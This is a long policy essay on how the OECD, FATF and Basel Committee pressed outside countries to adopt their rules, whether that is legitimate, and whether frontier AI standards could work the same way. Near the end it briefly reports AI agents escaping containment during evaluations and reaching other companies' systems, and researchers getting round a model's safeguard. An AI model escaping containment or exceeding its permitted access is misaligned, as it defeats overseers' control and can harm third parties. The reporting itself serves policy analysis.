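Caribbean leaders began coordinating their response at a summit in July 2000. Because 25 of the 35 listed places were current or former British colonies, the havens took their complaint to the Commonwealth's finance ministers in September. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand belonged to both the Commonwealth and the OECD, so they had to listen to the havens as fellow members. In March 2001 the havens formed a joint body, the International Tax and Investment Organization.

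Small states mostly argued that the blacklist was unfair. The OECD had written the rules without them and judged them by those rules, while its own members Switzerland and Luxembourg kept their bank secrecy. The havens could also use the OECD's own language, because its 1998 recommendation referred to promoting a "level playing field". According to International Tax Review's *Tax havens demand action from OECD members*, several havens made their promises conditional on the rich countries dealing with their own tax havens.

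The small states also had allies in Washington. The Center for Freedom and Prosperity, a new lobby group that favoured tax competition, persuaded conservatives in Congress to write to the Treasury. The Congressional Black Caucus wrote too, out of concern for poor Caribbean economies. Tax Notes' *Christensen Asks O'Neill to Reject 'Harmful' OECD Tax Initiative* (2001) records that the delegate for the US Virgin Islands, which was on the list, also wrote to the Treasury.

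### Washington changes sides

The Clinton administration had co-chaired the OECD forum and welcomed the list. President Bush's Treasury secretary, Paul O'Neill, at first supported the other G7 finance ministers, but on 10 May 2001 he announced that the United States would not back efforts to dictate other countries' tax rates or systems. By July the Treasury had won three changes, which O'Neill described to a Senate subcommittee in *OECD Harmful Tax Practices Initiative* (2001). The OECD would not apply sanctions to havens any earlier than to comparable members. It would no longer call a place uncooperative for hosting companies with no real business. Havens would have until 30 November to make their promises.

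According to Hishikawa's *The Death of Tax Havens?*, the OECD later moved that deadline to February 2002 and put off sanctions until April 2003. By then it was asking havens only for transparency and for information about named taxpayers on request. It got promises from 31 jurisdictions, including the six that had come forward early, while seven refused to make any. It dropped three others from the list. The last three holdouts, Andorra, Liechtenstein and Monaco, came off the list in 2009.

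Many of the havens' promises to reform contained what became known as the "Isle of Man clause", which let a haven wait until every other listed place and every OECD member, including Switzerland and Luxembourg, had committed to the same rules. In 2003 the havens extended the condition to competitors such as Hong Kong and Singapore.

Sullivan (2007), in *Lessons From the Last War on Tax Havens*, counted about 15 agreements to exchange information between the 30 OECD members and the 33 havens that had committed to cooperate, with another 40 on the way. A complete network would have needed 990. Deposits in Cayman banks by customers other than banks had roughly tripled since 1998, to $610 billion. Much of that money belonged to investment funds with legitimate reasons to be there, so the growth doesn't measure evasion, but the OECD's campaign had clearly not driven depositors away.

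### Why the charge of hypocrisy worked

*Havens in a Storm* (Sharman 2006), based on fieldwork and interviews in 22 countries, argues that the OECD backed down because defending a double standard would have hurt it more than retreating. The OECD can't fine anyone, and its influence depends on its reputation as a body of impartial experts. The havens persuaded officials and the press that it was bullying small countries into following rules its own members ignored.

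I think the argument also worked because it was correct. If Jersey had given up secrecy and Switzerland had not, the Munich dentist could have moved the money to Zurich. Jersey would have lost the business, and Germany would still have collected nothing. O'Neill acknowledged that some havens would not sign agreements with the United States unless their competitors did.

Washington probably ended the threat of sanctions, while the havens' argument about consistency shaped what they had to promise. The campaign faltered within months of a change of US president, and a Treasury that disliked the project might have abandoned it whatever the islands said. The United States also had less to lose from a weaker project, since it already had information agreements with five of the 35 havens and most other OECD members had none. But O'Neill kept the demand for information, and Sullivan thinks the Isle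 of Man clause, which came from the havens' complaint about Switzerland and Luxembourg, did more damage to the project than the changes the Treasury won.

### The lists return in 2009

During the financial crisis, governments needed revenue and voters were angry with banks. In February 2009 the Swiss bank UBS agreed to pay $780 million to settle American charges that it had helped customers hide money. That April, the G20 leaders declared at their London summit that "the era of banking secrecy is over".

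The OECD published a new list the same day, based on the number of agreements each place had signed to exchange information on request. Twelve agreements were enough for a clean record. This time Switzerland, Luxembourg, Austria and Belgium were among the places that fell short. China's objections kept Hong Kong and Macau off the list.

In September 2009 governments rebuilt the Global Forum, which since the first campaign had brought together OECD members and havens that had committed to cooperate. It now has more than 170 members, all with equal standing and subject to the same peer reviews. In 2013 it gave its lowest rating to Luxembourg, an OECD member, as well as to the British Virgin Islands, Cyprus and Seychelles. This equality is limited, because the Forum mainly judges whether countries follow the standards, while the OECD still does most of the drafting.

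The OECD's test, which required havens to sign 12 agreements to exchange tax information, was easy to game. Tax Research UK's *Time to black list the tax haven whitewash* (2011) reports that a fifth of the havens' agreements were with Greenland, Iceland and the Faroe Islands, and that many others were between havens. The agreements were also weak, because a country such as Germany could ask about a taxpayer only if it already knew the person's name and could explain its suspicion.

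### Automatic exchange and hidden deposits

Under automatic exchange, a tax authority receives information about its residents' foreign accounts without first having to suspect anyone of evasion. In 2010 the United States threatened to withhold tax on payments to foreign banks that did not report on their US customers, which led banks around the world to do so. The OECD wrote a general version of this system, the Common Reporting Standard, in 2014. A bank asks each customer where they are resident for tax. Once a year it sends the names, balances and income of foreign residents to its own tax authority, which passes them to the customers' home countries. If a German dentist earns €40,000 of interest abroad, the German tax office can then compare that figure with the dentist's tax return. The first exchanges took place in 2017, and more than 100 jurisdictions now take part.

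Niels Johannesen and Gabriel Zucman tested the older agreements in *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (2014), using BIS data on the deposits that each country's residents held in each haven. An agreement between a country and a haven reduced the deposits that the country's residents held there by about 11%. Total deposits in havens did not fall noticeably. Much of the money moved to havens that had no agreement with the owner's country, and the least cooperative havens gained most. The Isle of Man had said this would happen if the rules didn't cover everyone.

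Studies of automatic information exchange find larger effects on total offshore deposits. Elisa Casi, Christoph Spengel and Barbara Stage estimated in 2020 that the Common Reporting Standard cut cross-border deposits in offshore centres by 11.5%. In a 2019 IMF working paper, Sebastian Beer, Maria Coelho and Sébastien Leduc estimated a 25% fall from automatic exchange and found no significant effect from exchange on request. The estimates differ partly because the studies cover different periods and sets of agreements.

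Some money still moved, and Casi and her colleagues found signs that it was going to the United States, which has not adopted the standard. Deposits are only part of hidden wealth, since an owner can switch to property or art. A 2023 report on global tax evasion by Annette Alstadsæter, Zucman and others used broader data and estimated that about a quarter of offshore financial wealth still escaped tax, down from most of it a decade earlier.

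The havens therefore won in 2002, but by 2018 most of them were handing over far more information than the OECD had asked for in 2000. They kept their low taxes on foreign business, at least until the global minimum tax.

### The European Union's list

Blacklists are still in use. *Effective Tax Blacklists* (2025) distinguishes two ways they work, through damage to a country's reputation and through sanctions. By 2017 the OECD's list, drawn up for the G20, contained only Trinidad and Tobago. Tax Justice Network's *Empty OECD tax haven blacklist undermines progress* (2017) objected that the OECD was still testing whether countries exchanged tax information on request in the year that automatic exchange began.

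The EU published its own list of 17 places that December, including South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The EU screens only countries outside the bloc, so Luxembourg, Ireland and Malta are exempt. It also listed American Samoa and Guam but not the United States. A representative of Invest Barbados, quoted in IFC Review's *How Credible Are Tax Haven Blacklists?*, says that blacklists have served to hold back small financial centres that compete with larger ones.

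### The fight moves to the United Nations

Most developing countries are not tax havens, and many lose money to them. The Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against tax havens, estimates that lower-income countries lose $47 billion a year, equal to 49% of their public health budgets. In 2022 the African Group, led by Nigeria, won a UN resolution that opened the way to a tax treaty negotiated by all UN members.

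Eight wealthy countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan, voted against the terms of reference, according to *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026). The United States left the talks in February 2025, objecting among other things to the move away from consensus. Eurodad's *UN Tax Convention negotiations* (2026) reports that negotiators now have formal drafts of three binding agreements: a framework convention, a protocol on taxing cross-border services and a protocol on tax disputes. The sixth negotiating session opened in Nairobi on 30 November 2026, and the final texts are due at the General Assembly in September 2027.

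Countries are again disputing information exchange in the UN tax talks. According to Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention* (2025), a page of running notes on the talks, Norway, France and Switzerland told the Nairobi session that the convention might duplicate existing systems. Nigeria wanted a legal instrument for countries outside those systems. A country normally has to collect the same data from its own banks and keep it secure before it can receive data automatically, and many poor countries cannot yet do this. Including every country in the talks hasn't guaranteed strong commitments. Sierra Leone's delegate complained that the article on taxing the very rich "ensures effective discussion about taxation".

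### An exemption for American companies

The OECD's current project is a global minimum tax of 15% on large multinationals, which more than 135 countries agreed on in 2021. If a French group has a subsidiary that earns $100 million in a jurisdiction with no corporate tax, the minimum tax is $15 million, ignoring allowances for staff and buildings. That jurisdiction can collect the tax itself. If it doesn't, France can, and if France doesn't either, other countries where the group operates can.

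The last step alarmed Washington, because other governments could tax American companies' profits even if the United States never adopted the rules. President Trump withdrew the United States from the project on his first day back in office in January 2025. That May, Congress considered an extra tax on investors and companies from countries whose taxes it called unfair. In June the other G7 countries agreed to exempt American groups, and Congress dropped the proposal, according to Mondaq's *The Side-by-side Package And The Global Minimum Tax*.

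The wider group of countries adopted the exemption on 5 January 2026, on the grounds that the United States already taxes its companies' domestic and foreign profits adequately. Other countries can apply for the same treatment, but at the time only the United States had it. If the subsidiary in the example belongs to an American group, the place where it operates can still collect the $15 million, but no other country can collect it under the minimum tax.

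Small states got equal treatment in 2001 by shaming the OECD. In 2025 the United States got an exemption from the minimum tax by threatening OECD members with taxes. Small states under pressure to adopt the tax can now revive their old argument about unequal treatment by pointing to the exemption for the largest economy. They still have a good reason to collect the tax, because otherwise another country may take the money.

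### Two campaigns in the same summer

Ten of the 15 places that the FATF named in June 2000 were also on the OECD's list. All ten changed their money-laundering laws, but in April 2002 Liechtenstein, the Marshall Islands and Nauru still refused the OECD's terms, and most of the others had made only cautious promises. Because the same governments responded differently to the two bodies, their size and dependence on foreign banks can't explain the difference.

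| | OECD | FATF |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among members | Switzerland and Luxembourg abstained | Members decided by consensus, with both countries taking part |
| American support | Ended in May 2001 | Grew after September 2001 |
| Standard | "Harmful" tax practices, including one criterion that the OECD struggled to apply | Forty Recommendations in place since 1990, and 25 published criteria |
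| Equal treatment | Later deadline for members | Only non-members on the list, but members had already gone through evaluations |
| Who would act on a listing | Tax ministries and parliaments | Banks |

Two cases are too few to show which of these mattered most. American support looks hardest to replace, because the OECD's campaign weakened soon after losing it and revived when Washington pursued UBS. The last row of the table may matter nearly as much. A bank that sees a country on a money-laundering list worries about fines, but a customer who wants to avoid tax may use a list of tax havens to choose where to put money.

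The FATF could also answer the charge of hypocrisy better than the OECD could, because it had put pressure on one of its own members. In February 2000 it threatened to suspend Austria unless the country abolished anonymous savings accounts, and Austria gave in. The OECD could not point to similar action against Switzerland, one of its members. The FATF's 2000 list was still unfair, however, and complaints about that helped end it.

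## Whether it is legitimate to bind countries that had no vote

Even if Switzerland had given up bank secrecy in 2000, the Caribbean tax havens could still have complained that nobody had asked them about the OECD's rules. Countries outside the FATF and the Basel Committee can make the same complaint. As an argument, it runs like this:

1. Those who must live under a rule should have a say in making it.
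2. The rules of the FATF and the Basel Committee bind outsiders in practice.
3. Outsiders have no adequate say in those rules.
4. The clubs' power over outsiders is therefore illegitimate.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane argued in 2006 that a legitimate institution has the right to make rules, and that others have reason to comply even with rules they would not have chosen. A finance minister can think the FATF's rules are sensible and still think it had no right to impose them.

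### Who is owed a say

The principle that everyone affected by a rule should have a say in it includes far too many people if taken literally. California's limits on exhaust fumes change how Japanese companies build engines, but few people think Japanese voters should vote in California. Cabrera (2007), writing about the World Trade Organization, proposes "democratic symmetry", under which people's input should match the reach of the rules. California's limits are written for cars sold there, whereas the FATF addresses its Recommendations to every country, grades each country's compliance and names those that fall short. The FATF therefore owes outsiders much more of a say than California owes Japan.

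Defenders of clubs reply that good results can make up for the lack of a vote. Nye and Keohane, in *Between Centralization and Fragmentation* (2001), describe a "club model" in which officials from a few rich countries settled one subject at a time, largely out of public view. They argue that the legitimacy of international bodies depends partly on accountability procedures and partly on effectiveness. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, argues that international institutions can have some legitimacy because of what they achieve, even if they are undemocratic and were not created by free and fair agreement.

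Good results can justify binding countries that had no vote only if the rules achieve them and they benefit the people who pay for them. The FATF's results are weak by its own ratings, and nobody has measured how much crime its rules deter. The finance ministry of a poor state also pays for controls that mostly protect people elsewhere. The Basel Committee can defend itself more easily on results, because a country's own depositors gain when its banks hold more capital.

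### Legal freedom to refuse

No treaty obliges outsiders to adopt either club's rules, and Ethiopia and many other non-members have kept older bank capital rules without obvious harm. The objection that non-members had no vote therefore mostly fails against the Basel Committee, except where a country's banks need approval from foreign supervisors.

Non-members' adoption of the FATF's rules is hard to describe as voluntary. All 23 governments on its first blacklist changed their laws, and a government that fears being listed is under pressure even if its fear is exaggerated.

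Defenders can also argue that nobody has a right to a dollar account. If a bank in New York may turn away a customer it distrusts, then a country that loses its accounts has not been punished. This is persuasive when a single bank refuses, because the customer can try another. But the FATF gives the same warning to banks in every large financial centre at once, which leaves the customer few places to go. A club with that much power has some of a regulator's duties, such as giving reasons and hearing the other side. The FATF does both by publishing its action plans and letting officials argue their case in person.

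### Consent through the regional bodies

Defenders can also point out that outsiders accepted the Recommendations when they joined a regional body. In 2006 the UN General Assembly, where every state has a vote, adopted a counter-terrorism strategy that encouraged governments to implement the Recommendations.

The commitment governments make when they join a regional body is less voluntary than it looks. The FATF refers countries that belong to neither it nor a regional body to its listing process, so a government may join only to avoid that process. The UN General Assembly endorsed a text that most of its members had not written, and the FATF has since rewritten it. The Assembly only encouraged states to follow the standard, which falls well short of authorising a blacklist.

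Buchanan and Keohane don't accept the consent of states as a sufficient test of legitimacy, because weak states may have no tolerable alternative and many governments that consent do not represent their people. They also reject global democracy as a test. *The politics of legitimacy* (2010) summarises the standard they propose instead. Democratic states must continue to consent to the institution. It must also meet substantive criteria, such as respecting basic human rights, doing better than any feasible alternative and keeping to its own rules. Finally, outsiders must be able to monitor it and get its goals and procedures revised.

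### Whether a universal body would do the job

A body open to all states would answer the objection that some countries had no vote, if it acted. *The Paradox of International Action* (The American Interest, 2006) observed that complex institutions outside the UN already set the rules for everything from bank settlements to internet domain names, and warned against placing too much hope in the UN.

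Governments negotiated the UN Convention against Corruption in under two years, finishing in 2003, and more than 190 parties have joined. They review each other's compliance, much as FATF assessors do, but they normally publish only a summary of each review unless the country agrees to release the whole report, and they have no blacklist. States that expect to be reviewed are unlikely to vote for a harsher system, so a universal replacement for the FATF would probably have milder penalties.

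That is a good reason to have a club, but a weaker reason to run it as the FATF does now. The FATF would be more legitimate if it gave outsiders a stronger voice, which it could easily do. But the objection does not justify outsiders in ignoring the FATF, because a country that lets terrorists raise money harms people abroad who had no vote in its policies either.

### Three different complaints

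Critics often combine the lack of a vote with two other complaints, that clubs apply their rules unequally and that innocent people suffer the consequences. Any of the three can be true without the others.

India has had a seat in the FATF since 2010. Yet Aakar Patel, chair of Amnesty International India's board, says that its government used the FATF's recommendations to tighten laws that it misuses "to target and silence critics". *Farewell to Westphalia* (2025), a book sceptical of state power over money, quotes him, so this is one side's account. If he is right, India's critics have the same problem as the civic groups that lost access to their bank accounts in Uganda, which has no seat.

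A vote also does not guarantee equal treatment. All members of the Global Forum on tax information have equal standing, but the United States has not joined the automatic exchange of account data on the terms that most of them accept. Conversely, the FATF could treat outsiders even-handedly without having given them any part in writing its rules.

The remedies also differ. Giving non-members seats and consulting them addresses their lack of a vote, and grading countries consistently addresses unequal application of the rules. Exporters and migrants' families who lose a bank account need other help, such as exceptions for aid or public support for correspondent accounts.

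### Whether the FATF treats the United States like everyone else

Outsiders have good reason to suspect unequal treatment, since the FATF has never listed a G7 country. Its evaluation of the United States, published on 1 December 2026, is the best recent test of that suspicion.

The FATF produced its evaluation of the United States jointly with the Asia/Pacific Group and the Caribbean FATF, whose members include several places on the first blacklist. According to ABC Color's *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos* (2026), the United States did well on nine of the 11 outcomes and had adequate laws for 30 of the 40 Recommendations. American courts convicted 6,441 people of money laundering between 2021 and 2025, and the authorities recovered more than $18 billion in criminal assets.

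The two low ratings were for supervising businesses outside finance and for preventing criminals from hiding behind companies. American lawyers, accountants and estate agents still have no comprehensive duties against money laundering. The FATF also rated the United States non-compliant on company ownership in 2016. After Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021, which required companies to tell FinCEN who owned them, the FATF raised that rating to largely compliant (FATF, *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering*, 2024). In March 2025 FinCEN exempted American companies and American owners from the requirement. The rating is now partially compliant.

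The exemption covered more than 99% of the entities that previously had to file, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress (ABA Banking Journal, *GAO*, 2026). The GAO recommended that the Treasury look for other ways to reduce the risk, and the Treasury disagreed. Pycraft's *FATF US evaluation 2026* (2026), a critical commentary that quotes the evaluation, says the assessors expected about 11,667 foreign companies a year to report under a law that Congress meant to cover 32 million companies. The assessors found that the United States had not shown that the smaller scope was proportionate to the risks.

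FinCEN made the exemption for US citizens and residents permanent in August 2026, five months after the assessors' visit. Citing privacy and security, it plans to delete data about Americans from about 15 million earlier reports by domestic companies. It also points out that banks still have to check who owns their corporate customers, according to IBTimes UK's *FinCEN Corporate Transparency Act Rule Change* (2026). In its roadmap, the FATF asks the United States to remove the exemption within three years.

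Under its published tests, the FATF was right not to send the country to its listing process. The country was rated weak on ten Recommendations and two outcomes, well below the thresholds in the Tarova example. The remaining test counts only the six core Recommendations, which do not include company ownership. A small non-member with the same ratings would have had the same result.

The FATF also put the United States in enhanced follow-up, which requires closer monitoring than Canada got the same year. Canada had more weak outcomes, with five rated moderate, but it had no low ratings and went into regular follow-up, according to The Legal 500's *A Passing Grade With Homework* (2026). This difference in treatment is hard to reconcile with simple favouritism towards Washington.

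The ratings are unfair because a poor one threatens some countries more than others. A small country may fear that foreign banks will close its accounts, but the United States does not face the same threat because no bank can do without New York. Even a rich member can feel the pressure. Australia had also left lawyers and estate agents out of its money-laundering law, which The Legal 500's *Out Of The Grey* (2026) says exposed it to a genuine risk of grey-listing. Its parliament extended the law to them in November 2024. The US government instead relaxed its rules on company ownership, and the Treasury presented the country's evaluation as praise.

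The stronger test will come around the end of 2029, when the three years run out. If the exemption is still in place and the FATF makes no public statement of concern, outsiders will have clear evidence that the FATF applies its rules unequally.

### What the reforms changed

Both clubs have tried to answer the complaint about votes.

| Reform | What changed | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee widened in 2009 | Membership grew from 13 to 27 jurisdictions, with Brazil, China, India and South Africa among the newcomers | No low-income country has a seat |
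| FATF expansion since 1989 | Membership grew from 16 to 40 | South Africa is still the only African country with its own seat |
| FATF guest seats | A few outsiders attend plenaries under their own flags | Guests cannot block a decision |
| Public consultation | Outsiders, charities and banks can comment on drafts | The members decide what to accept |

The FATF has expanded more by population than by number of members. Its founding countries had about a seventh of the world's population in 1989, while today's members, including suspended Russia, have about three-fifths. Indonesia, which was on the first blacklist, became the 40th member in October 2023, according to the U.S. Treasury's *FATF Advances Efforts to Counter Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing* (2023). The people still without a seat live mostly in Africa, the Caribbean, Central Asia and the poorer parts of Asia, as do the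 people of many of the listed countries.

New members seem to have changed the rules only slightly. In a 2016 chapter on emerging countries and Basel III, Andrew Walter found that these countries were still not very engaged in the Committee's work years after they joined. The hardest bargaining over the 2017 package was mainly between the United States and European members, over how far banks could use their own models to lower their capital requirements.

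There is some evidence that new members influenced the details. Basel III requires banks to hold assets they can sell quickly, mostly government bonds. South Africa and Australia, which both joined in 2009, had too few government bonds for their banks to hold. The final text lets such countries use alternatives, such as a paid credit line from the central bank. It also makes allowances for Islamic banks, which cannot hold ordinary interest-paying bonds. The Committee might have written these exceptions anyway, but they suit the new members unusually well.

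Outsiders have had at least as much success without a seat as with one. They won changes to the Basel Committee's rules on trade finance and the FATF's rules on charities. The biggest concession came in 2002, when the FATF agreed with the IMF and the World Bank to stop adding countries to its first blacklist. Outsiders had votes in both institutions, and the FATF needed the institutions' help.

A club could gain legitimacy without losing much enforcement power by giving outsiders more say over the text of its standards than over individual listings. If the nine regional bodies could block changes to the FATF's Recommendations, the FATF would have to win over the countries that will apply them. Power to block listings, however, would let each body protect its own members, which would make the threat of a listing much weaker. The drawback of a veto over the text is that revisions would be slower,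 which matters when criminals move to new technology quickly.

### Pakistan as a hard case

Pakistan belongs to the Asia/Pacific Group and has no FATF seat. In early 2018 the United States and Britain, with support from France and Germany, nominated it for the grey list over the financing of groups such as Lashkar-e-Taiba, which killed 166 people in Mumbai in 2008. According to press reports, China and Saudi Arabia initially opposed the listing but later dropped their objections. The FATF listed Pakistan that June and removed it in October 2022, after the country completed two action plans totalling 34 items.

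In Pakistan's case, the strongest argument for the FATF's legitimacy is that it achieved more than the alternatives. The UN Security Council put Hafiz Saeed, the founder of Lashkar-e-Taiba, on its sanctions list in 2008, but a Pakistani court did not convict him of financing terrorism until February 2020, when the country was on the FATF's grey list and faced possible blacklisting. The rule against financing terrorism also protects Indians, who have no vote in Pakistan.

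The harm to innocent people is hard to establish. The best estimates of what a listing costs imply that an economy the size of Pakistan's, about $350 billion a year, loses $0.9 billion to $2.2 billion a quarter around the listing date. But official remittances to Pakistan rose from about $20 billion to $31 billion a year over the period, partly because the pandemic led people to switch from informal brokers to banks. Migrants' families as a group evidently kept their access to money from abroad, although some small firms and charities may have lost theirs.

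The FATF had the worst record of following fair procedures. It listed Pakistan after a nomination by rival and allied governments, without waiting for a new evaluation. India, Pakistan's main adversary, co-chaired the group that reviewed Pakistan's progress, and in 2019 Pakistan's finance minister asked the FATF to replace India as co-chair. India's foreign minister later took credit for keeping Pakistan on the list. Outsiders could read what Pakistan had to do, but they could not find out which members had argued for keeping it on the list.

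The Asia/Pacific Group's October 2019 evaluation supports the listing itself. It rated Pakistan low on 10 of the 11 outcomes and found weak laws for 30 of the 40 Recommendations, far more than a referral required. Pakistan would therefore almost certainly have entered the listing process without a nomination, though a year or so later. The FATF had good grounds for its demands, but India's part in the review made it easy for Pakistani politicians to dismiss them as Indian policy.

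A rule against chairing an adversary's case would have placed almost no burden on the FATF. The issue may come up again because, according to the U.S. Treasury, the June 2026 plenary approved the nomination of an Indian official, Vivek Aggarwal, as the FATF's next vice-president.

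## What would have to hold for frontier AI standards to work the same way

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which a few companies train on tens of thousands of specialised chips. Its dangers can cross borders as easily as dirty money. If one country lets a developer release a model with weak safeguards, criminals can use it against hospitals and banks anywhere. Andrew Bailey, who runs the Bank of England and chairs the FSB, wrote to the G20 in August 2026 that these risks "will not respect national borders" (Roland, 2026, *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*).

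### Proposals that borrow from finance

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes an Advanced AI Governance Organization that would set safety standards, help countries implement them and possibly check compliance. It cites the FATF and the international agencies for civil aviation and nuclear energy as precedents, and lists persuading countries to take part among the main difficulties.

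Robert Trager and colleagues proposed "jurisdictional certification" the same year. An international body would certify countries, not individual companies, as meeting its standards for overseeing AI. Members would refuse imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a similar plan in which an international agency would check how well each country regulates frontier AI, and countries without its certificate could not import advanced chips.

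The AI companies have looked to a different part of finance. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed an American body modelled on FINRA, the private regulator of US stockbrokers. As TechCentral describes the plan, AI companies would pay for the body and independent experts would hold most seats on its board. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, every frontier model would have to pass them before release in the United States, wherever it came from. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the idea within about a day. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had argued for a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models.

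On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Stan cites a report that the three companies plan to run it without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027 (*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). They had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Gadinis prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls (*Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, 2026).

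| Proposal | Who gets judged | What failure costs |
|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Countries | Exports made with AI, and possibly chips |
| Belfield | Countries | Advanced chips |
| Hassabis | Models | Nothing at first, later the US market |
| Standards Authority | Companies and their models | Not announced |

Only the plans by Trager's group and Belfield work like the FATF, by putting pressure on governments. The companies' own plan is also less like FINRA than the comparison suggests. US law requires most brokers to join FINRA, and a broker that FINRA expels can't do business with the public. No such law would back the Standards Authority.

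In the Financial Stability Board's *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026), Bailey more modestly asks authorities to support safe model release "on a global basis". The FSB has since made AI one of its priorities for 2027, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026).

The FATF worked because ignoring it carried real penalties. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US telecoms regulator, said in TechCentral that the same was true of the Basel Committee, but penalties mattered much less there. Its capital rules spread partly because they protect a country's own depositors. An AI body could likewise expect countries to copy rules that protect their own citizens, such as a duty to report incidents, without much pressure, but it would need pressure to spread rules that mainly protect people elsewhere.

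### Six conditions

A club that wants to bind outsiders to that second kind of rule needs the following, judging by the financial record:

1. Outsiders depend on a hub that members control.
2. Private firms face penalties for serving outsiders who break the rules.
3. Assessors can measure compliance with the standard.
4. Assessors can see what happens inside the country.
5. The main powers agree.
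6. The rules still do some good when some people evade them.

An AI club would have one advantage over the FATF, which has to reach every country. Belfield thinks governments can control frontier training by watching five to ten of the world's biggest companies, which are based in very few countries. Other countries matter mostly as hosts of data centres, as customers, and as places where somebody could adapt a published model for harm.

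### Chips, cloud services and models as the hub

Chips are the most concentrated of the possible hubs. According to Belfield, many steps in their supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the nuclear goods under joint export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. But a chip maker can only refuse to sell more chips, and those already sold keep working, whereas a New York bank can close a foreign bank's account at any time.

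A cloud provider, which rents out computing power, can end its service as a bank can, but it has no such leverage over an AI developer that owns its chips.

A developer can also cut off access to a model that runs on its own servers, and in June 2026 the US government made one do so. Days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the commerce secretary placed both models under export controls. Researchers at Amazon had got round a safeguard on Fable 5. Anthropic said they did it by asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws. The government told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. New York banks close honest correspondent accounts for much the same reason,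 because they cannot easily tell them from the risky ones.

The shutdown proved that the US government can cut off the whole world's access to a leading model overnight. But it is poor evidence that doing so would make another government change its laws. The order was not tied to any standard that a foreign government could meet, so Kenya, for example, could not have restored access by passing a law.

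Outsiders can also download some AI models, whereas a bank cannot get a dollar account that way. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. The Chinese company Zhipu published the weights of its latest model, and its founder, Tang Jie, argues that broad access makes AI more secure. No authority can recall weights once they are public.

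### Who would do the bank's job

In AI, cloud providers and chip sellers are best placed to do what correspondent banks do in finance, if governments make them liable for what their customers do. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that cloud providers already record which chips a customer uses and for how long, because they bill for it. A 2023 US executive order required them to verify the identity of foreign customers, but the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025.

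Customers could avoid reporting thresholds by splitting their orders among providers. If a provider must report anyone who uses 10 million chip-hours, a customer who buys 9 million from each of three providers gets 27 million without appearing in any report. Money launderers split cash deposits for the same reason. Order splitting is limited for now because training one model across three companies' data centres is awkward, and regulators could stop it by making providers pool their figures.

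Liability would also have the same side effects as in banking. A cloud provider that earns a few thousand dollars a year from a university in Kampala but fears a fine of millions has a strong incentive to drop the university.

Australia plans to put the liability on AI developers instead. On 10 November 2026 its government said it would legislate duties for every frontier AI company that wants to operate there. Companies would have to manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation and report incidents rapidly, with "significant penalties" for those that fail, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The announcement gives no start date or definition of which models are covered. The plan will show whether a mid-sized market has any power over these companies, since an AI company could probably give up Australia, whereas few international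 banks could give up New York. It also differs from the fines on correspondent banks, which made those banks enforce rules against others, because it would make developers answer for their own conduct.

### What assessors could measure

The closest equivalent in AI law to a bank's capital ratio is the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ansari notes that training computation for frontier models has doubled about every six months, or 64-fold in three years. At that rate, a threshold that covers only the largest model today would in three years cover models trained with one sixty-fourth as much computation as the largest.

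Developers report these figures themselves, and Ansari finds that none of the EU, the United States and Britain has an independent technical way to check them. A developer can also stay under the limit by training a small model to imitate a large one.

Governments care about what a model can do, and tests of that are still immature. After the Amazon researchers got round Fable 5's safeguard, the commerce department thought the problem serious enough to restrict the model. Anthropic disputed its seriousness, showing that less capable rival models could do the same, and the two sides had no agreed test to settle the matter. Hassabis's plan makes testing compulsory only after the protocol has proved "effective and robust".

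Tests of AI systems can themselves cause damage of a kind that IMF stress tests of banks never have. In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped containment during an evaluation and reached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic reported that its systems had reached other companies' systems during evaluations after a configuration error gave them internet access.

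A club could avoid much of this difficulty by grading regulators, as assessors do against the Basel Core Principles. Two officials with access to the files could already determine whether the law requires developers to give notice of a large training run, whether the regulator can stop a release, and how many days a company has to report an incident. The grades would probably differ between countries, since Bailey wrote in his letter that many jurisdictions lack protocols for developing, releasing and deploying frontier models, according to Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20*. But the grades would measure laws better than the results of those laws.

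### What assessors could see

Checking results requires knowing what the chips in a country are doing. Ansari rates 20 hardware-based methods and concludes that the ones an international treaty most needs are the least developed. The clearest example is a tamper-resistant meter on each chip that counts its operations. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the meter and another four years to get it into enough chips, so they would finish between 2032 and 2034 if they started now.

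Cruder methods already exist. Electricity use can show that a building holds many chips, but not whether they are training AI or running a climate simulation. Software that sorts computing jobs by type has identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative conditions, but nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to fool it.

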